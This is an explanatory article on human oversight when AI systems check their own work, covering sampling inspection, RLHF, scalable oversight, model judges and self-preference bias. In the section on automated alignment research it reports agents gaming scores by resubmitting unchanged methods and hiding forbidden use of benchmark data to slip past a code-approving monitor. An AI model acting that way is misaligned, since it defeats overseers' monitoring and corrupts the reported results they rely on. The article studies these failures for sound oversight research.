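# Human oversight of AI systems that evaluate their own outputs

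## From human inspection to machine self-checking

Human oversight of AI systems means people monitoring, judging, correcting or stopping what those systems do. People used to do this by inspecting the work themselves. Increasingly, they see the work only after an AI system has criticised, scored or tested it, and often that is the same system that produced it.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a shop's checkout page that sometimes charges customers twice. The agent changes six files, writes some tests and keeps working until they pass. A second copy of the same model then reviews the change and reports no serious problems, only a badly named variable. The developer sees a summary, the review, the passed tests and an "approve" button, but has to click once more to see the change itself.

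The agent here is the generator, the AI system (or the role it plays) that produces the work. An evaluator is the model, test or person that judges the work. The checkout change has passed two evaluators, the tests and the second copy, and the developer is about to be the third. Self-evaluation is checking done by the model that produced the output, another copy of it or a closely related model. The developer provides the human oversight, though perhaps not much of it, because someone who approves the change after reading only the summary has judged only the generator's description of it.

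People began delegating parts of inspection about a century ago, long before language models existed. Each time, someone stopped checking one thing and started checking another.

### Inspecting goods and testing programs

A factory can have someone examine every piece to keep defective goods from leaving, but this is often impractical. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the usual reasons: the test destroys the product, or checking everything costs too much or takes too long. Acceptance sampling is a compromise in which an inspector draws a random sample from a lot, counts the defective pieces in it, and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on that count.

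NIST places the first use of sampling inspection in the US military's testing of bullets during the Second World War, but engineers in the Bell telephone system had it well before that. *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (Dodge and Romig, 1941) dates one version to 1924 and another to 1927. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) had already given the aim as protecting the buyer at the least inspection expense.

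Suppose a buyer receives lots of 1,000 pieces and will tolerate a one-in-ten chance of accepting a lot in which 3% are defective. The inspector can meet that requirement by drawing 75 pieces and accepting the lot only if none is defective, by drawing 170 and allowing up to two defective pieces, or by drawing 325 and allowing up to six. The plans differ in labour because any lot that fails on its sample goes to full inspection. If the factory's usual output is 0.45% defective, the 75-piece plan sends 28.7% of lots to full inspection and requires inspecting an average of 340 pieces per lot. The 170-piece plan sends only 4.2% of lots to full inspection and requires inspecting an average of 205 pieces per lot, which is the minimum.

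Under that plan the inspector no longer looks at about four pieces in five, and relies on a sample and a threshold instead. The buyer loses any assurance about a particular piece, so Dodge and Romig made an exception for characteristics vital to the product's function, for which full inspection may still be right. In their mathematics, they also assumed that the sample is random and that the inspector never misses a defect.

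In software testing, programmers run a program on inputs for which they already know the right outputs, and compare the results. These tests can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none, a limit that *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (2017) restates in its review of checking methods. A series of passes also doesn't support a probability estimate as a factory sample does, because someone usually picked the test cases rather than drawing them at random from the inputs the program will meet. Programmers stopped reading the output of each run and looked instead at a list of passes and failures, and much of the human judgement moved earlier, into deciding what to test.

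At the end of the 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed the program checker, which is closer to self-evaluation. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes it as a second program that runs after the first on every input. The checker either certifies that the first program was correct on that input or declares it buggy, and it may rerun the first program on modified inputs to decide. According to a grant abstract in Grantome, a database of research awards, formal verification establishes correctness on all inputs before the program runs, whereas a checker gives only a probabilistic guarantee about one input.

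A checker can test a program's answer by running the same suspect program again, as graph isomorphism shows. Two graphs (networks of points and lines) are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. When a program answers yes and supplies the relabelling, anyone can confirm it, which is the example in another abstract in Grantome. A no comes with nothing to confirm, so the checker flips a coin to choose one of the two graphs, scrambles its labels at random, and runs the program on the first graph and the scrambled one. If the original no was right, a correct program will answer yes for a scrambled copy of the first graph and no for a scrambled copy of the second. If the original no was wrong, scrambled copies of the two graphs are indistinguishable, and the program's answer can match the coin only by luck, half the time. After twenty rounds, the chance that a wrong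 no goes undetected is below one in a million.

Here the person examined the checker instead of the outputs. That only helps if the checker is easier to trust than the program, and *Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* notes that later researchers stressed keeping checkers simple. It adds that no checker can detect an error that entered the data before the program ran. The guarantee rests on a mathematical fact about graphs that holds however badly the program behaves, but there is no comparable fact to rely on when two copies of a language model read the same checkout code.

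### Rating what language models write

Tests and checkers need a specification, a precise statement of what an output must do. Nobody has one for a helpful answer or a fair summary, so developers of language models turned to human raters. The standard way to use their ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) outlines how this worked at the AI company Anthropic. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a paid rater marks the better one. After collecting tens of thousands of these comparisons, the developers train a second model, called the preference model or reward model, to predict them. It takes any response and returns a score. In the usual formulation, if responses A and B score s(A) and s(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B)))). Equal scores mean an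 even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. During reinforcement learning, the original model produces responses, the preference model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the original model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The preference model's score predicts which response raters would pick. Whether a response is true, or its code works, affects the score only to the extent that raters noticed, so a response that merely looks right to them earns the same reward as one that is right. Most training outputs are also never seen by a person. Bai and colleagues point out that the reward already comes from an AI preference model, not from immediate human oversight. Raters looked at a comparatively small set of pairs, and the preference model extrapolated from those to everything else.

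Developers also lost an overview of the human feedback because, as Bai and colleagues observe, nobody can feasibly summarise tens of thousands of labels. Some of those labels may not even reflect human judgement. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that knowledge workers increasingly outsource their work to chatbots, which defeats the purpose of asking people.

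Human raters miss flaws even when they inspect outputs themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques describing the faults in an output. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when given these critiques. The same model learned both to summarise and to critique, so when the summary was also machine-written, the model was evaluating its own output and a person made the final judgement. Most of the flaws that assisted raters recorded came directly from the model's critiques, so much of their work had become deciding which critiques were sound.

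In Constitutional AI, a model replaced human raters in labeling harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had the model compare pairs of responses against about ten written principles, while people still labeled helpfulness. For harmlessness, people no longer reviewed pairs of responses during training. They reviewed the principles and the finished model, whose answers crowdworkers still compared with those of other models. Anyone can read and dispute ten principles, which is an advantage over a large private set of labels, although Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way. They also warn that AI supervision further automates decisions and quite possibly obscures them.

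By 2025 and 2026, checking had become part of producing the work. A coding agent of these years writes a change, runs the tests, uses the error messages to try again, and may repeat this many times before anyone sees a result. Another copy may then review the result. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives an economic reason for delegating checks. Even if people can work out whether a given action of a very powerful model is acceptable, doing so for every action will be too expensive in training, and even more so in deployment. The paper describes giving the job to a cheaper AI system, which scores outputs during training or monitors actions in deployment. A language model that scores outputs or chooses between them is called a model judge. Cheap judges can check far more cases than people can, but they are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker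 than the systems they oversee.

The developer with the checkout page is at the end of this shift from human inspection to machine self-checking. The developer sees the final change and the evidence that the agent and its copy assembled for it, but not the agent's failed attempts or any test it rewrote because the test kept failing.

### Too hard to judge, or too much to read

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with an office-cleaning robot. The real aim is something like a result the user would approve of after examining it for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training example, so the robot must learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible.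 These signals track the aim imperfectly, since a robot can also leave no visible dirt by hiding the mess under a rug.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposed making better use of limited careful judgement. The system would see the true evaluation, which is hard to obtain, on only a small fraction of its attempts (a first experiment might use a random 10%). It would learn which easily obtained signals predict that evaluation, and under what conditions. The paper also considers asking a person to approve potentially unsafe actions, but human judgement is limited there too, because there may be too many actions to check or they may come too fast to judge.

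In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus instead on supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Reviewers' time is then not the only limit, because extra time may do little for a reviewer who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

To study this before such systems existed, researchers adopted a design called sandwiching. They pick a task on which a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts judge the result at the end. In the first trial, answer keys replaced the experts, and the non-experts chatted with an unreliable assistant. They beat the assistant working alone by about 10 percentage points, and their own unaided scores by up to 36. The trial was small, with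 five people and 100 questions for each of two tasks, and the analysis left out one person per task who had done far better than the others without help.

The two tasks were difficult for different reasons. One consisted of exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. The other asked about a story of some 5,000 words, which would take a fluent reader 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, divides the problem of scalable oversight in the same way, into the high cost of frequent human evaluation and the inherent complexity of what AI systems do. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, but the inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback even with perfect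 information and extended time.

The remedy depends on whether a reviewer with unlimited time gives reliable verdicts. If so, the problem was volume, and something like Dodge and Romig's approach can help, in which reviewers check a sample from each batch and inspect the whole batch if the defects exceed a threshold. If the verdicts are still unreliable, sampling does not help, because it assumes the inspector misses nothing, and a larger sample would only estimate the reviewer's beliefs more precisely.

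Much real work falls between the two. An evaluator could judge some outputs in principle, but only after extensive research that nobody has time for. The checkout change is probably one of them. A good engineer could find out in an afternoon whether a customer can still pay twice, but has forty other changes waiting.

### What effective oversight requires

Effective overseers need more than time and skill. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and derive four things a person needs to do that: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, so the same conditions define meaningful oversight.

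Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An overseer lacks it if the stop button does nothing or if the workplace disregards the overseer's actions by default. The developer has causal power if rejecting the change keeps it off the checkout page.

Epistemic access means knowing well enough, though not necessarily perfectly, what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. For the checkout page, this might mean knowing which part of the code handles a payment that times out and goes through again.

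Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying focused on the task. Their example is someone monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. A reviewer's mind may wander in much the same way by the fortieth approval of the day.

A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests. Someone with ill will fails this condition, but so can someone whose roles conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must guard against unfairness in an AI tool while also inviting only the strongest candidates to interview. A developer who has to approve a change and also ship it by Friday faces a milder conflict of this kind.

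On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A developer who could not have known about a fault therefore does not become morally responsible for it by clicking an approval button, even if the record shows that they signed off. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* about this kind of arrangement, which gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm and so creates an illusion of human control.

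Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, adopts the same four conditions. Gaube and colleagues turn the requirements into questions about a real workplace. On monitoring, they ask whether the relevant information is available to the overseer, and whether the overseer can detect it and interprets it correctly. The double charge might be missing from the summary or recorded in a long log that nobody opens, or the developer might notice it and think it harmless. On intervention, they ask whether the overseer can act, which takes skill, authority and willingness, and whether any useful action is feasible at that moment.

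They also separate real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where someone monitors aggregate results and redesigns or retrains the system. The developer who approves each change is doing real-time oversight, while a colleague who tracks how many approved changes later break something is doing systemic oversight. The colleague may be able to do this well even when nobody has time to read each change.

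Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by the overseer's condition, whereas Gaube and colleagues assess it by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The two measures can give different results, since an attentive, well-informed developer may still miss a subtle fault. They can also differ when a careless developer approves a hundred changes without incident because the agent happened to get them right. Crediting the overseer with a low rate of harm requires knowing what the rate would have been without them. Neither account specifies how much knowledge or power an overseer needs. Sterz and colleagues deliberately keep their wording vague because effectiveness comes in degrees and the level required depends on the stakes.

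Self-checking affects epistemic access more directly than it affects the other three conditions. If the developer reads only the summary, the test results and the review, everything they know about the change comes from the model that wrote it.

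## How an AI system checks its own work

The second copy that reviewed the checkout change followed one of several procedures developers use for self-evaluation. The procedures differ in how much of the generator's reasoning the evaluator sees, and in whether the evaluator returns a new draft, a list of faults, a score, a vote or a statement of confidence.

### Revising, reviewing, scoring and voting

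In the simplest procedure, the model checks its work within a single conversation. It writes a draft, critiques it when prompted to look for mistakes, and then, when prompted again, revises it based on the critique. The software may repeat this cycle a few times. The input at each step is the whole conversation so far, including the reasoning behind the draft. The output is another draft, often with no clear statement of whether the old one was wrong.

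Access to its earlier reasoning helps an AI system catch a slip, such as a dropped minus sign, more than it helps catch a false assumption. If the coding agent wrongly assumed early on that the payment provider ignores repeated requests, that assumption is still in the conversation during the review, and the agent may well take it for granted.

Revision can also spoil good answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 900 right, and then reviews them all. If it corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers but changes 5% of the right ones (45) to wrong ones, it ends up with 895 right. A model that starts out more accurate has more right answers that revision can spoil.

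*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models of the time often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell after they tried. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, but nobody has those answers in real use.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so much of the revision now happens before anyone sees a draft. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked such models to pick the sounder of two research proposals. Every model whose effort they could adjust became more accurate when it used more computation, although the gains shrank at the higher settings. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from catching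 mistakes and how much from reasoning better from the start. Coding agents also run tests, which give them the outside feedback that the models in the 2023 experiments lacked.

In another procedure, a fresh copy of the model lists faults in the finished work. It starts a new conversation with the task and the output, but without the reasoning in between. The local version of Anthropic's *Code Review*, for example, runs as a separate agent with its own context window (the text a model can draw on at one time). The fresh copy has to work out independently what happens when a payment request arrives twice, so it is more likely to find that the provider does not ignore the repeat.

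The copy also lacks information it might need. If the developer told the agent to leave an odd-looking rule alone, a copy that never saw the instruction may report the rule as a bug. The agent's reasoning can also reach the copy through the work itself, for instance in a code comment stating that the provider ignores repeats. Ebadian and colleagues found that model judges sometimes repeated a flawed proposal's plausible rationale as evidence in its favour. Starting a new conversation also doesn't change what the model learned in training, so the two copies may make the same errors.

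With a rubric, the system checks an output against written criteria instead of answering an open question about whether anything is wrong. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) treats a judge as a model combined with a prompt that contains the criteria and the required output format. The judges mostly received a question and another model's answer, and returned a verdict with two options, such as harmful or not harmful, along with an explanation. The researchers began with 37 conversational models, dropped those that could not produce usable output, and compared the remaining models' verdicts with human labels on 534 items. GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with the labels.

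Those models are now old, and one person wrote all the labels, so the result shows only agreement with a single annotator on fairly direct questions. The best prompt also depended heavily on the model, so a team that switches to a newer judge should probably retest its rubric. A rubric covers only what somebody thought to write down, so a change with clear names, good error messages and a test for each new function could score well and still have a bug that charges customers twice.

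Biskupski and Kleber also tried a second-level judge. They called the same model again, gave it the original task and the first judge's full output, including its explanation, and told it to correct any errors in the reasoning or the verdict. This method also uses revision after criticism, but revises a verdict instead of a draft.

Several copies can also vote on each finding. One or more copies first list possible faults. Other copies then each receive one finding with the relevant material and vote on whether it is real. The software keeps the findings that win a majority. Ebadian and colleagues used this kind of vote while building their benchmark, requiring a majority of several checkers to agree that an extracted proposal was faithful to its source paper.

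Suppose three copies of an AI system vote on whether each listed fault is real, and each copy confirms a real fault 80% of the time and a spurious one 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority confirms about 90% of the real faults and 10% of the spurious ones. But if a fault is subtle and each copy confirms it only 30% of the time, the majority confirms it about 22% of the time, which is worse than asking one copy. Voting makes the more likely individual verdict even more likely. It also can't add a fault that no copy listed, so it mainly removes false alarms.

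The check that takes the fewest resources is to ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a percentage, so that the software can send doubtful outputs to a person. For this to work, the confidence must vary from case to case and be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. In *Tampered ML*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence on every item, so its confidence could not be used to pick out doubtful answers. Several other models, choosing between paired proposals, were less confident when the sound one came second, even on pairs where they chose it in either order.

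### When checking is easier than producing

Self-evaluation is most useful when a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. This is clearly true of some tasks, such as sudoku, where finding a solution takes search but checking a completed grid only takes going through nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The completed grid contains everything the evaluator needs, as does a relabelling that shows two graphs to be isomorphic.

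Finding fault can also be easier than writing because a critic needs to find only one error, while the generator has to get every part right. For example, a critic can show that a change to checkout code is wrong by finding one sequence of events that charges a customer twice, such as a payment timing out, the customer clicking again, and both payments going through. But to approve the change properly, an evaluator must rule out every sequence that ends in a double charge, which may take as much understanding of the code as writing the change did.

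Checking gives little advantage when the evaluator has to rely on the same knowledge that produced the answer. If a model gets a date wrong from memory, checking the date from memory relies on the same faulty information. Looking it up would be easy, but that check uses an outside source. Ebadian and colleagues point out that deciding between two research designs may require running both, so even an expert may be unable to decide on paper.

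A model can be good at generating work but poor at judging it, or the reverse. It may write sound experiments yet fail to spot a flawed one, or it may spot flaws that it regularly introduces in its own designs. A strong record as a generator therefore doesn't establish that a model is a good evaluator, and developers have to test its judgment separately.

### How many errors get through

A check's usefulness depends on its hit rate, the share of faulty outputs it flags, and its false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs it flags by mistake. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10% are faulty, and the check has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The check flags 80 of the 100 faulty outputs and 45 of the 900 sound ones. The other 875 outputs pass, and 20 of them, or about 2.3%, are faulty.

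If the hit rate is only 30%, the check passes 70 wrong outputs along with the same 855 sound ones, and about 7.6% of what passes is wrong. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are wrong before the check, h the hit rate and f the false alarm rate, the share still wrong among those that pass is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

| Wrong before the check | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flagged per 1,000 | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among passed |
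|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 125 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 75 | 40% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% | about 58 | 14% | 0.2% |

With the weaker check, passing review should barely raise a developer's confidence in the work, since the risk of a fault falls only from 10% to 7.6%. In the last row, the generator improves and the check stays the same. Very little faulty work gets through, but six out of seven flags are false alarms that someone has to deal with.

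Adding another check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed. A second evaluator with an 80% hit rate and independent errors would catch 16 of the 20 wrong outputs that the first one passed, reducing the share of wrong outputs to about 0.5%. If the second evaluator misses the same 20, the share does not fall.

Teams often don't know these rates for their own work. A hit rate measured on obvious faults is a poor estimate of the rate for subtle ones, which are more likely to pass. The calculation also counts every error equally, although missing a double charge is usually more serious than missing a misnamed variable.

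### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard for an AI system to self-evaluate because they usually can't be tested until someone has paid for the experiment. AI agents now propose experiments as well as carry them out, and if flawed proposals aren't filtered out at the start, the work that follows is wasted. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,099 real proposals, arguing that without a reliable first filter, autonomous agents risk scaling up flawed methods.

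*Tampered ML*, from October 2026, tests the question under more controlled conditions. Ebadian and colleagues took experiments from well-regarded machine learning papers and used language models to write each one up as a proposal. They made a second version of each proposal with one planted flaw, such as tuning one method more than the method it is compared with. The proposals are about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. A judge sees the research question and both versions, and chooses the sounder design.

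Each judge sees all 1,858 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time. It gets credit for a pair only if it chooses the original both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. An older model, Opus 4.6, was right about 66% of the time when each presentation counted separately, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs because reversing the order changed many of its verdicts.

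The judges' explanations show that the models had often noticed the flaw but dismissed it as standard practice, or preferred the flawed version because it gave more detail. In one pair, a model called it a red flag that the tampered design left certain failures out of its win rate, but praised the same exclusion when the order of the designs was reversed. On a harder subset of pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when told that one design contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. Real reviewers rarely get such a hint, but it is easy to write a prompt that tells the judge to look for a defect.

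Comparing two nearly identical proposals is also easier than judging one alone, because the judge can focus on where they differ. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each proposal alone from 0 to 100, Opus 5 gave the sound version the higher score in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it compared the proposals side by side, and rubrics written for each item didn't close the gap. An agent that reviews its own plan has no sound version to compare it with, so the lower figures are more relevant.

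The benchmark may make models look worse than they are. Its makers removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. People with graduate training in machine learning also reviewed a sample, from which the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs have a real and consequential flaw. But reviewers upheld only 52 of the 79 pairs that all three of the strongest models in that comparison failed. Real proposals may be harder to judge, though, because they can have several interacting weaknesses and nobody has marked where they are. The study didn't measure how well unaided people do, so it doesn't show whether a human reviewer would be better.

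*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did include a human comparison, but on the vaguer question of which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers assessed each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

At first the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Some had misread a proposal, but many disagreed about how well a technique would work or how to weigh importance against feasibility. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer for each of the 92 remaining pairs. Scores from other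 researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, matched this preference an estimated 77% of the time.

The models' accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, where chance was 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest and was the only model to improve with more computation both when comparing proposals and when scoring them singly. Opus 5, which did very well on *Tampered ML*, was near chance. The models struggled partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, against the rubric's instructions. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

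With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was only just distinguishable from guessing, and the ranking of the other models means little. The standard of correctness is also less firm than it is for a planted flaw. A model that disagrees with the researchers may have poor judgement or different expectations about what will work. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussions, a short time to assess a research plan.

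OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, like Opus 5, scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could match researchers, because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

### When the result can be measured

AI systems do much better at research when an experiment can correct them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. All ten already had benchmarks.

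Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any result. Once an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then measured how far the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. If the untrained model scored 60% and the trained model scored 80%, the method had closed half the gap.

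The evaluator combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero, even if it closed 90% of the gap on two others. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability and kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains largely held up in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

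Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers' ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, though, because the researchers could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it somewhat. Still, the agents are useful because they can make repeated attempts. An agent that picks a bad idea loses half an hour of training and gets a low score, which is feedback that the judges in *TASTE* never receive.

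*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports a similar contrast for the choice of experiments. On eight open-ended research tasks, a model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half the experimental computing. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because these tasks measure more than how well a model judges a written proposal. A model that judges written plans poorly can still do well if it learns quickly from the results.

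The measurable work in Chen and colleagues' study depended on people first deciding what counts as deception or sycophancy and finding benchmarks that capture it, work that is harder to measure. When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Agents also looked for ways around the measurements. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to get it past the monitor that approved their code. The monitor itself ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, but they may have missed other cases.

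## Why a model's verdict on its own work is weak evidence

There are two reasons to doubt the second copy of the coding agent when it approves the checkout change. The copy may rate the change higher than its quality warrants because the change looks like its own work, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Or the copy may treat every author alike and still miss the double charge, because it makes the same false assumption about the payment provider as the agent did. Mistakes that both the generator and the evaluator make are shared errors. Hiding the author's identity might reduce self-preference, but it would not prevent shared errors.

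### Separating bias from quality

Most research on self-preference starts from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). They had language models judge summaries of news articles and found that the models could recognise their own and favoured them. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them.

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Suppose a model compares its answers with a rival's and picks its own 70% of the time. If its answers are better in 70% of the pairs, the overall rate is no sign of bias. If they are better in only 50%, the extra 20 points need another explanation. Researchers therefore need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the model they are testing.

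One solution is to use tasks with answers that a program can check. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) took 177 programming problems with 5,685 hidden tests and turned each test into a yes-or-no criterion. A judge model read a model's code and predicted whether it would pass each test, and running the code gave the true answer. For the tests that the code failed, they measured how often the judge predicted a pass. They divided this error rate on the judge's own code by the rate on code from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

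Eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. Two Claude models had ratios of about 1.7, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B had about 6, and GPT-5 had about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, so its ratio is relative to a very low error rate on other models' code. On a second set of tasks, with criteria such as using no commas in the answer, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

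Shared errors probably contribute to these ratios. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes the code, it may misread the problem again when it predicts whether the code will pass. It would then approve its own faulty code more often than other models' faulty code, even without favouring itself. A program can show that the verdict was wrong, but not whether a repeated misreading or self-favouritism caused it.

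Where no program can check the answers, researchers can compare a judge with a panel of other judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Because all the judges rank the same answer, a model does not count as biased merely for ranking its own good answer first.

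All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins alone would have given different results. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but its gap was only 0.97 places because the other judges also tended to put it first. The larger Qwen model ranked its own answer above only 30% of competitors, but still 0.73 places higher than the other judges did.

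The models also judged 200 simulated doctor-patient consultations. The average gap there was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the models saw. The gap doesn't show which judge was right in either setting. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so they used the average judgment of seven other models as a proxy for clinical quality.

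Researchers can also match answers for quality before asking the judge to choose between them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two separate models score 20 models' answers to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. They treated two answers to the same question as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. They then compared how often a judge picked its own answer from such pairs with a baseline that excluded its answers. More capable judges often showed no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes showed more.

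The matching of answers by quality is only approximate. When three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, their groupings agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable agreement, since Yang and colleagues chose close cases for this check. Still, in some of the "equal" pairs one answer was better, and a judge could rightly prefer it.

### How much of the preference survives

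*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that even studies with reliable reference answers have overestimated self-preference. Those studies count how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a right one. But the questions a judge got wrong tend to be ones it finds difficult. It may pick the wrong answer only because it can't tell which is right, and it might do the same if someone else had written it.

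Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with a control that replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the right answer the same. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the other model's 40% of the time, only the extra 10 points count as self-preference. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained.

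The results varied widely between judges. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of winning, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers a 31% chance, 5 points less than it gave other models'. Larger models tended to keep more of their self-preference after the correction. The researchers also repeated the test using only substitutes that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, so that a false belief would favour both versions equally. The overall findings were similar, though less precise.

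The 2024 news-summary experiment held up worst when rerun. GPT-4 was about 18 points less likely to pick its own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries on one set of articles, and about 23 points less likely on another. This is not strong evidence that GPT-4 was biased against its own summaries, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior and there were only 59 and 104 such cases. But it removes much of the support for the original claim that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries.

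Difficulty alone can't explain the medical results, however. A judge that ranked answers at random would, on average, put its own near the middle of the list. For a weak model like Qwen, that would look like self-preference, because the other judges put its answers near the bottom. But the other judges ranked answers from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra well above the middle, so random ranking would have moved those answers down. Instead, both models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, Terra by 2.22 places.

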